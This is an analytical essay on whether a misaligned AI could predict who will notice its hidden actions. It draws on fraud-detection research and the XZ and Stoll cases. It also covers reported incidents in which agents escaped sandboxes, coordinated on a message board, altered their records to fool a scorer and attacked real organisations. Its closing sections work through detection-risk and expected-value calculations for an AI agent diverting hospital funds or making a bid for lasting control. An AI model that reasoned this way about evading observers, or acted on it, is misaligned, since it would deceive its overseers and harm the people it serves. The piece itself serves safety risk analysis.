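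CONCERN had two advantages that a misaligned agent might lack. Its developers built it from the records of 217,166 hospital stays, while a purchasing agent might have a handful of cases in which a nurse questioned an order. CONCERN also detects a worry that a nurse already has, but an agent deciding whether to do something must predict whether doing it will worry anyone.

Older research suggests that forecasting a judgement can be easy when the forecaster has the same information as the judge. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from the 11 scales of a personality test. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, and turned those weights into formulas for diagnosing new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's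 approach consistently. They contained no understanding of mental illness, but they used the same 11 numbers as the clinicians.

The difficulty comes when the nurse has information that the AI doesn't. Let X be everything the AI can observe, and let Y be 1 if the nurse objects and 0 if not. The best forecast the AI can make is:

p(X) = P(Y = 1 | X)

Its average squared error is then:

E[p(X) × (1 − p(X))]

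A more intelligent AI may come closer to this limit by finding clues in X that others would miss, but only more information can lower the limit.

Suppose the agent's diversion leaves the hospital short of money, and the agent switches the ward to a cheaper dressing that the catalogue lists as equivalent. The nurse knows by touch that the cheaper one comes loose on damp skin. If the ward has used it before and the nurse complained each time, the agent can predict another complaint without knowing anything about skin. It may also have learned of the problem from other hospitals' reviews of the product.

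Now suppose the nurse objects only in weeks when the ward has a patient who sweats heavily, which is one week in five. If the agent can't see the patients' records, its best forecast is a 20 percent chance of an objection every week, with an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. With access to records that identify those patients, the error would fall to zero. The hospital's protection in this case comes from the agent's lack of information about the patients, not from the nurse's skill with dressings.

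The agent does worse when it doesn't know there is anything to find out. A sales representative may have mentioned to the nurse in the corridor that the firm stopped making a certain dressing last month, so an invoice for it would make no sense. Nothing in the agent's data would give it a reason to ask about that conversation. It would wrongly forecast a near-zero chance that the nurse would notice, rather than forecasting 20 percent and being cautious, much as the agents in Gruenbaum and colleagues' test answered the hardest questions without hesitating.

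Sometimes the nurse's knowledge makes no difference to the forecast. Anybody would complain about an empty cupboard, and a nurse who never complains will stay silent whatever the dressing feels like. People are also more likely to stay silent when they can't explain what bothers them, and even if they do speak up, others may not act. In Romero-Brufau and colleagues' study, nurses called a doctor or other clinician in at least 93 percent of cases where their worry level rose to 2 or higher. The clinician came to the bedside in 29 percent of cases at level 2 and 43 percent at level 4, though some may have dealt with the problem by telephone.

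Many hospitals have responded by accepting worry as enough reason to call an emergency team. In Britain, Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis after staff did not act on her family's concerns, also lets relatives ask for an urgent review. These rules cover concerns about patients, so a nurse who feels uneasy about a box of dressings would still have to explain why to the agent, which handles purchasing in this hospital.

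## Who catches hidden wrongdoing, and how?

Embezzlers and hackers also try to predict what the people around them will notice. Investigators have recorded thousands of their cases, so these records are the best available evidence on how people discover hidden wrongdoing. Many of the people who expose these offenders had no duty to watch them. But the records cover only offenders who were caught, and a capable AI might predict what its observers will notice much better than embezzlers and hackers do.

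### What gives dishonest employees away

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases in which people used their jobs to steal from or cheat their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audits 15 percent and managers' reviews 13 percent. Outside auditors found no more than 3 percent, and about 5 percent were discovered by accident.

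Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Customers and vendors together therefore exposed about 14 percent of all the frauds, roughly as many as managers' reviews did. An offender would have little reason to think about most of these tipsters individually. Checking may have been part of some employees' jobs, but ACFE does not count those employees separately.

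The median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. A third were detected within six months, while 5 percent lasted more than five years. Billing schemes, the closest match to what the hospital's purchasing agent is doing, lasted a median of 14 months. Automated monitoring caught frauds after a median of 7 months, but it detected fewer than 5 percent of cases.

These figures don't show that auditors are bad at finding fraud, because offenders may never attempt a fraud that an audit would catch. Most people who handle money know roughly what an auditor checks, and nearly nine in ten offenders took steps to conceal what they did. They attempt frauds they expect to get past the auditors, so they are often exposed by people they forgot or misjudged. If an AI modelled customers and vendors as carefully as embezzlers model auditors, tips might expose a smaller share of its actions.

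Offenders who know more seem to go undetected for longer. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Executives know the controls better, as a capable AI might, but they can also overrule people who ask questions, which an AI agent usually can't. ACFE's members reported that 84 percent of offenders had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. An AI agent wouldn't show some of these signs, such as buying an expensive new car.

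A different set of people exposes fraud committed by companies themselves. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; final version 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. They then excluded the cases revealed by the company's own management or board, which left 152.

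Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152 cases. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each. Auditors exposed about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues explain the employees' lead with Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas outside investors have to look for it.

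### The frauds nobody catches

Zingales told Fortune (2023) that it is very hard to know how common crime is, because researchers observe only the crimes that somebody catches. The same three economists addressed this problem by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest auditing firms. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies were also Andersen clients. These companies suddenly had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and their own staff began to examine them much more closely.

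For any group of companies, the rate at which frauds come to light is:

P(fraud and caught) = P(fraud) × P(caught | fraud)

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, made two assumptions. The first was that before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, so P(fraud) is the same for both groups. The second was that the extra scrutiny exposed every existing fraud at the former Andersen clients, so their P(caught | fraud) is 1. Dividing one group's rate by the other's then gives the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches:

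share caught = (rate at other companies) / (rate at former Andersen clients)

For example, if frauds came to light at 1 percent of the other companies and 3 percent of the former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch a third of frauds.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. The share caught ranged from 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed to 52 percent for cases where the SEC took action. Their best estimate was 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

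The first assumption seems reasonable. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on eight measures, and the two groups had similar rates again in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because even close scrutiny misses some fraud, so the true share caught is probably lower than a third. But the best estimate combines just 21 frauds that auditors exposed with 168 corrections to company accounts, and not every correction involves fraud.

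Even human offenders probably escape more often than not. In most cases that ordinary scrutiny missed, someone could have found the evidence by looking harder. But an offender who keeps trying is more likely to be caught eventually. Someone who runs five schemes, each with an independent one-in-three chance of discovery, would get away with all five only about 13 percent of the time.

### A noisy benchmark

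In early 2024 an attacker placed a backdoor, a hidden way of getting into a computer, in XZ, a free compression package that many Linux computers use. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the attacker, using the name "Jia Tan", had spent over two years as a diligent contributor to the project and eventually gained the power to release new versions.

In an interview on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, describes testing whether a colleague's change would slow the database by 1 or 2 percent. He was not looking for attackers. The results varied too much between runs, so he checked whether another program was using the machine. The remote login program kept using bursts of processor time, even though it was only rejecting strangers on the internet who had guessed wrong usernames.

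Freund ran a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It showed that logins were using XZ's compression library, which they should not have needed. He then remembered that about a month earlier, after some routine updates, his automated tests had reported memory errors involving the same library. He had failed to explain them and had stopped looking because he was travelling. He first suspected the people who package XZ for one version of Linux, but after a few days he traced the problem to the XZ project itself. When he published his warning on 29 March, the infected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux, according to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

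On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Freund explains that bursts of processor use made him suspicious before he measured the half-second delay in logging in. In the popular version of the story, he noticed the delay first. He could see the bursts because the machine was otherwise idle, and they lasted longer because he had turned off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor. On most computers, an open web browser would have hidden them. Posting as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

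The attacker could have predicted some of this. Many developers measure performance and check for memory errors, and the attacker learned about the errors and released an update meant to stop them. Freund was probably not the only person to see the errors. Mark W. (2024), writing to users of the error-checking tool, linked the discovery to an existing bug report at the software company Red Hat.

The rest depended on Freund, who told Oxide and Friends that it bothers him not to understand what a machine is doing, and that he might not have investigated the logins if he hadn't seen the earlier errors. An AI could have learned a lot about his habits from his about 15 years of public work on database performance. But Freund had no role in the XZ project, so the AI would first have needed a reason to single him out from everyone whose computer might run the package.

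### Seventy-five cents

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer, became a computer manager at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in 1986. Sifton recounts in *Hunt the hacker* that Stoll's first assignment, on his second day, was to find out why the previous month's computer accounts were 75 cents short. The laboratory charged people for computing time, and somebody had used a few seconds without paying. Stoll traced those seconds to a user who had no right to be on the system.

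Stoll explains in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the laboratory let the intruder continue instead of locking him out. It printed out what he did and tried to trace where he was connecting from, which took nearly a year and the cooperation of many organisations. The trail led to West Germany, where officials later announced the arrest of three hackers who had allegedly sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*.

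The laboratory investigated a missing 75 cents because a supervisor gave the problem to Stoll, a newcomer who had time for it and found it interesting. Anyone would predict that a large laboratory would ignore so small a sum, and would usually be right. An AI with access to the laboratory's files could have learned how the accounts worked and perhaps foreseen the discrepancy, but it would have had much more difficulty foreseeing that Stoll would treat it as a research problem. The intruder also misjudged what would happen after somebody noticed. He took his continued access as a sign of safety while the staff were reading everything he typed.

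Both cases are famous because somebody noticed. If 99 administrators in 100 would write off a 75-cent error, an intruder who ignores the risk will escape notice 99 times, and the public will hear only about the hundredth case. Freund nearly missed the backdoor, since he let the memory errors go and then stopped investigating the logins a couple of times. On the Microsoft podcast, the security researcher Thomas Roccia wondered how many similar attacks nobody has found. Freund was more hopeful, pointing out that few projects offer access to so many machines and that developers have caught other attempted backdoors at an earlier stage.

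The two stories show that one person's habits can defeat a patient attacker, but not how often this happens. ACFE's figures are a better guide to frequency, and accidental discoveries are a small part of them. Most offenders in those cases were caught in more ordinary ways, such as by a colleague or customer who saw a problem and told someone.

### People who notice and say nothing

Freund and Stoll lost nothing by reporting what they had found, but many people who report wrongdoing suffer for it. In the 2009 study by Dyck and colleagues, 82 percent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Almost half of employee whistleblowers did not give their names. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's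 fraud came out in some other way. The researchers note that people who stayed silent may have expected to lose even more than those who chose to speak.

Money can change whether people report wrongdoing. American law gives those who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

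Surveys differ widely on how many people report the wrongdoing they see. In 1980 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles federal workers' complaints about their treatment, found that about 70 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing had told nobody, most often because they believed nothing would be done. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research group funded by its members, 86 percent of American employees who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, and 79 percent of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. The surveys covered different workforces 40 years apart, and people may exaggerate how often they speak up.

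People are also less likely to report a problem when others around them stay silent. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. If people in groups of three had acted as they did alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38 percent. Employees who see the same strange order may likewise take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

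Having a formal reporting channel seems to help organisations detect fraud sooner. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, organisations with one detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without, though organisations that set up such channels may also be more careful in other ways. People who bypassed formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, so a single dismissive manager could stop many reports.

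An AI could predict much of this silence without knowing anyone well. Rewards and reporting procedures are usually written down, and an agent that reads an office's messages can see how managers treat people who complain. But some reasons for silence may be weaker when the suspect is a machine. An employee who reports an AI purchasing agent isn't accusing a friend or a boss, although criticising a system that management has just paid for could still feel risky. The supplier's clerk has even less to fear from questioning one of the hospital's orders, but that question, like the storekeeper's, would normally go to the agent itself.

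## What have AI agents believed about their observers?

AI agents often write down what they expect others to notice. Developers keep this written reasoning in a transcript, along with everything the agent read and did. In 2026, developers and outside investigators used transcripts to study several incidents in which agents attacked real organisations. As far as they could tell, the agents were trying to pass tests, so the agents had less reason to think about who was watching than an AI with long-term plans of its own would have. But the transcripts show what the agents assumed about the people and programs around them, and the companies' timelines show what people did when something looked wrong.

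### Eight weeks of warnings

The best-documented incident took place at OpenAI, which trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart and, in many cases, off the internet. In May 2026, some agents in training could not get a file they needed. They began leaving each other notes in a shared service that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. In July, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a new board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took over parts of its systems between July 11 and 13.

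OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to follow what people knew at each stage.

| Date | What people saw | What followed | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or why it mattered | Reporting |
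| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Response |
| July 4–7 | The shared service broke down, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and tests resumed on July 7 | Reporting, and so part of the response |
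| July 8–13 | OpenAI did not detect the new board or the attack | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Exposure |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data | Finding it odd |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders investigated and stopped the tests | None |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence and made the link, and OpenAI announced it the next day | None |

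Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew about the first board more than six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have acted on it did not.

The decision on June 27 is harder to explain. The responders had traced the alert to the right agents and knew the agents were using an improvised message board. One likely reason they let the run continue is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere can look like a test going well. The staff may also have grown used to odd behaviour, as the shuttle engineers did with damaged O-rings, but a timeline can't show that. They also didn't learn until July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service on June 26.

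The staff discovered it because the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. This time they acted quickly, but mainly to block the security weakness and report it to the software's maker. They did much less about the agents' habit of looking for each other and working together. By the end of July 8, the day after the tests resumed, agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

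After the attack, Hugging Face did not know who had broken in. OpenAI knew that its agents had repeatedly escaped their limits, but not that they had harmed anyone outside. Even after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI at first approached the company only as a customer worried about its own data.

Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off the July 19 alert. That activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI staff found the stolen credentials and called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have led to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

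### A check that did not exist

The best evidence of what the agents were thinking comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which focuses on the week of the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board had joined the attack.

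To pass ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the weakness didn't let anyone in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the right flag without doing the task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it.

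The agents held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts. They had studied the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine how each agent had obtained its flag and disqualify those that had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check. Agents that had seen a flag they weren't supposed to have called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find where it first appeared. Some of them warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

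The agents spent much of their later work trying to satisfy this imagined reader. They looked for ways to make a cheat appear honest, including altering the records of their own actions, and some managed to make small changes. They also wanted to know what the scorer checked, and hoped to find out from other runs of the test stored at Hugging Face. METR concludes that the attack grew out of these efforts, and that the agents seemed to care more about understanding the scorer than about stealing answers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful.

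The agents had a published description of the test but didn't know a fact about how OpenAI had set it up, much as an AI might know the hospital's manual but not what the storekeeper does on a busy Monday. They also had little chance to correct themselves. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't try the flag, see the result and change its mind. Hundreds of agents were comparing notes, but this didn't help because they shared the same mistaken belief. The agent that founded the board told a newcomer, as fact, that the scorer was strict.

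The agents rarely mentioned people when reasoning about their records. At least a fifth of the agents, or about half under looser definitions, expressed a clear interest in altering those records. In every case METR saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

The agents were also surprisingly careless about their written reasoning, where they planned their cheating even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the plans. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. METR isn't sure why the agents took this risk. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. The agents overestimated the scrutiny of their actions, but they didn't expect their reasoning to be read as closely as METR's investigators later read it.

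METR used AI programs that it describes as often unreliable for much of the reading, and agents may have thought about people without writing it down. But the agents' behaviour fits what they wrote. They held on to flags that would have passed, which makes sense only if they expected a stricter check. Agents worried about OpenAI's staff would also have had good reason not to overload a service that the staff maintained.

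### Real people in an imagined simulation

Anthropic found a different kind of error in four incidents involving its own models. Each began with a hacking test built by the same outside company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models broke into real organisations' systems and did not try to conceal what they had done.

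Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier part of the transcript, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The original had the same evidence but interpreted it in a way that let it continue the task.

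An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It eventually saw its mistake and stopped. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, it usually went on attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely.

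A model that believed the internet was only a copy would have little reason to hide from anyone but its testers, because there would be no programmers or customers on it who might complain. Opus 4.7 did not have this belief and didn't hide either, perhaps because it thought the attack was allowed.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm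 when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of the network's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

So when an agent writes about its observers, it may be justifying its decision to continue rather than stating the prediction it is acting on. What it writes can still mislead a reader. Anthropic tested a new AI monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that the monitor would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real.

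Mythos 5 also took most of the unauthorised actions in the AI Security Institute's tests in July, including the attack on the software project that Demir noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models.

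That agent disguised itself, using false identities to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). An agent can evidently describe people as simulated and still try to work out what would persuade them.

### Suspecting a test

The idea that other people are simulated is a version of a broader suspicion that the whole situation is a test. In a pre-release test that AISI reported in December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The suspicion was correct, but a figure from tests alone doesn't show that a model can tell a test from real work, because it might be just as suspicious in ordinary use.

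The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the same models' behavior in roughly comparable cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test transcripts, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of transcripts from real use.

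The models could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but even a fairly low rate of false alarms matters when tests are rare. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 70 percent of tests and 14 percent of real tasks, and one task in a hundred is a test. When it voices suspicion, the chance that it is right is:

P(test | suspicion) = (0.70 × 0.01) / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05

About nineteen in twenty of the AI's suspicions would be wrong. It could do better with other clues, such as knowing that its developer usually runs tests before a release.

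Hsu and Arnesen also found that the models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls this somewhat surprising, since one might expect models to behave better when they think they are in a test. Part of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was about. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Those that recognized that they were being tested but thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took the warning itself for a trick. The researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that the test cases only roughly matched the real ones.

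Anthropic's two newest models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that a model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

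Compared with the agents in the Hugging Face attack, some models now seem more aware that others read their reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网). OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

### Why the next case could go differently

OpenAI's agents imagined a reader that did not exist, while Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. These errors are weak evidence that AI is bad at predicting what people will notice. The agents at OpenAI wanted a passing score, which depended on a program, so they had little reason to study the staff. An AI whose plans depended on the staff would have more reason to study them.

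Some of the errors would also be easy to correct. An agent with access to the scorer's settings could have seen that the second check was missing. OpenAI and METR have since published much of what those agents got wrong, and later models may learn it in training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning has generally become less common in its newer models. The company also acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may already understand their oversight better than researchers think, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. As with fraud, investigators could study only the incidents that were discovered.

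The conduct of the people involved is also hard to generalise from. At OpenAI, they had signs of trouble in front of them in May, June and early July, and no agent had to outwit them to keep going. An AI might therefore need much less skill to escape human attention than the most worried people assume. But the responders were watching a hacking test with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so they expected to see attacks, whereas the hospital's accountant doesn't expect the purchasing system to steal.

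People also change what they do after a bad experience. In June the on-call staff let the run continue. On July 20, with much stronger evidence, responders blocked the test from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. An AI that had learned from the June decision how OpenAI's staff treat such alerts would probably misjudge their response to the next one.

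## What happens when an AI acts on an imperfect picture of its observers?

OpenAI's agents expected a check that did not exist, and Mythos 5 wrote as if real people were simulated. Suppose a more careful AI overestimates the risk of some actions and underestimates the risk of others, so that its errors average out to zero. The action it chooses will still usually be riskier than it estimated, because it picks the one that looks safest, and an action may look safest partly because the AI has underestimated its risk.

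### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions. An executive who picks the investment with the highest estimated value should expect it to do worse than the estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. In an example from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options are all worth nothing, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the figure is about 2. A popular way of evaluating decision rules built from data still gives over-optimistic results for much the same reason, according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026).

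The same thing happens when an AI looks for the lowest detection probability. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent could divert money in 100 ways. Their true detection probabilities average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The agent's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error that also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimates therefore vary more than the true risks do:

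√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 points

The lowest of 100 values from a bell curve is typically about 2.51 standard deviations below the average. So the agent picks an action that seems to carry a risk of:

10 − 2.51 × 2.83 ≈ 2.9 percent

Half of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between the actions and half from error, so on average only half of the chosen action's apparent advantage is real. The action appears 7.1 percentage points safer than average but is only about 3.5 points safer. Its true risk therefore averages about 6.5 percent, more than twice what the agent expects.

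The estimates still help the agent. An action chosen at random would carry a 10 percent risk, and perfect estimates would lead it to one with a risk of about 5 percent. A more capable AI might also think of more options, which would make its choice safer but its estimate less accurate:

| Actions to choose from | Apparent risk of the chosen action | True risk, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 7.8% |
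| 100 | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The gap depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between actions. Smith and Winkler found in simulations (corrected in 2007) that the disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. In the hospital example, halving the errors to 1 point would narrow the gap to about 1.1 points (4.4 percent expected, 5.5 percent true).

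The agent's errors could also be much larger than in the example, where its estimates have a correlation of about 0.71 with the true risks. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.197 with real people's answers. If the agent's estimates were that weakly correlated with the true risks, the action it chose from 100 would carry a true risk of about 9 percent, hardly better than a random pick. Predicting survey answers is a different task, so this calculation shows only how much the agent's risk depends on its accuracy.

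### What a well-calibrated AI would do

An AI that knows about the optimizer's curse can correct for it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, by more when the estimate is less reliable. If τ is the standard deviation of the true risks and σ that of the errors, then:

corrected risk = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − average)

In the example, the fraction is one half, so the agent would correct its estimate from 2.9 percent to about 6.5 percent. It would then be well calibrated, meaning the risks it expects match how often detection happens.

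A calibrated AI would act less often, because more actions would look too risky. It might also choose different actions. Suppose it estimates a 3 percent risk for an action that affects people it barely knows, and a 5 percent risk for one that only familiar colleagues would see. The first estimate has an error of 4 percentage points and the second an error of 1. The corrected risks are 8.6 and 6.0 percent, so the second action is the better choice, though it first looked riskier. The AI's lack of knowledge about people would therefore somewhat deter it from actions that affect them.

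Current models are not well calibrated about their own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of completing coding tasks. In one experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them and would therefore earn nothing on average by accepting every contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and made money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models made fairly rational decisions given their inflated estimates.

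Those models are now old, but some newer ones are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. An AI that overrates its chance of success may also overrate its chance of going unnoticed, though neither study tested this. The models in the contract experiment could also learn from several failures in a row. A misaligned agent may be shut down after its first failure, in which case only later models could learn from it.

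Calibration has a more basic limit. To correct its estimates, an AI has to know how wrong they tend to be. It can work this out for kinds of observer whose reactions it has predicted before, but not for kinds it has never thought of. Suppose a hospital volunteer tidies the storeroom on Saturdays, and has a 5 percent chance of exposing the diversion whichever method the agent uses. If the agent has corrected its estimate for everyone else to 6.5 percent, the true risk is:

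1 − (0.935 × 0.95) ≈ 11 percent

The agent could assume that any action has some chance of being discovered unexpectedly. It might know, for example, that about 5 percent of the frauds in ACFE's records came to light by accident. But records of human fraud are a poor guide to who might discover an AI's actions by chance. The agent also still wouldn't know which actions the volunteer would see, so it would become more cautious about everything without getting better at choosing between actions.

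### When acting pays

How much this caution matters depends on what the AI stands to gain and lose. Let d be the detection probability, G what the AI gains if nobody detects it, and L what it loses if somebody does, both compared with carrying on as before. Acting pays on average when:

(1 − d) × G − d × L > 0

which is the same as:

d < G / (G + L)

Suppose a small theft is worth 1 unit to the purchasing agent. If the hospital catches the agent and shuts it down, the agent loses everything it expected to achieve later, worth 20 units. The theft is worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. An agent that trusts its estimate of 2.9 percent will steal. At the true risk of 6.5 percent, it loses about 0.37 units on average, so a calibrated agent would not steal.

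Now suppose the AI is considering a bid for lasting control, after which nobody could ever shut it down. If success gains it 180 units and failure still loses it 20, the bid has a positive expected value at any detection probability below 90 percent. The AI would make the same decision whether the risk is 2.9, 6.5 or 11 percent.

Uncertainty therefore deters the theft far more than the bid. If an AI cares only about average results, uncertainty about a probability matters only when it changes the AI's average estimate. When the best guess is close to zero, uncertainty usually raises that average, because the true risk can be much higher than the guess but not much lower. Suppose the AI's best guess is 3 percent, but it sees a one-in-ten chance that someone it has overlooked makes the risk 50 percent. Its average estimate is then 7.7 percent, which is high enough to rule out the theft but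 not the bid.

Uncertainty about being caught can even encourage an AI to make the bid for control. An AI that was sure it had a 95 percent chance of being caught would hold back. If it instead thought there was a one-in-five chance that the risk was only 50 percent, its average estimate would fall to 86 percent, low enough to make the bid worthwhile. A bid for control would affect far more people than a small theft, so the chance of detecting it might well be high enough to deter the AI. The AI would then be held back by the high chance of being caught rather than by any difficulty in predicting people.

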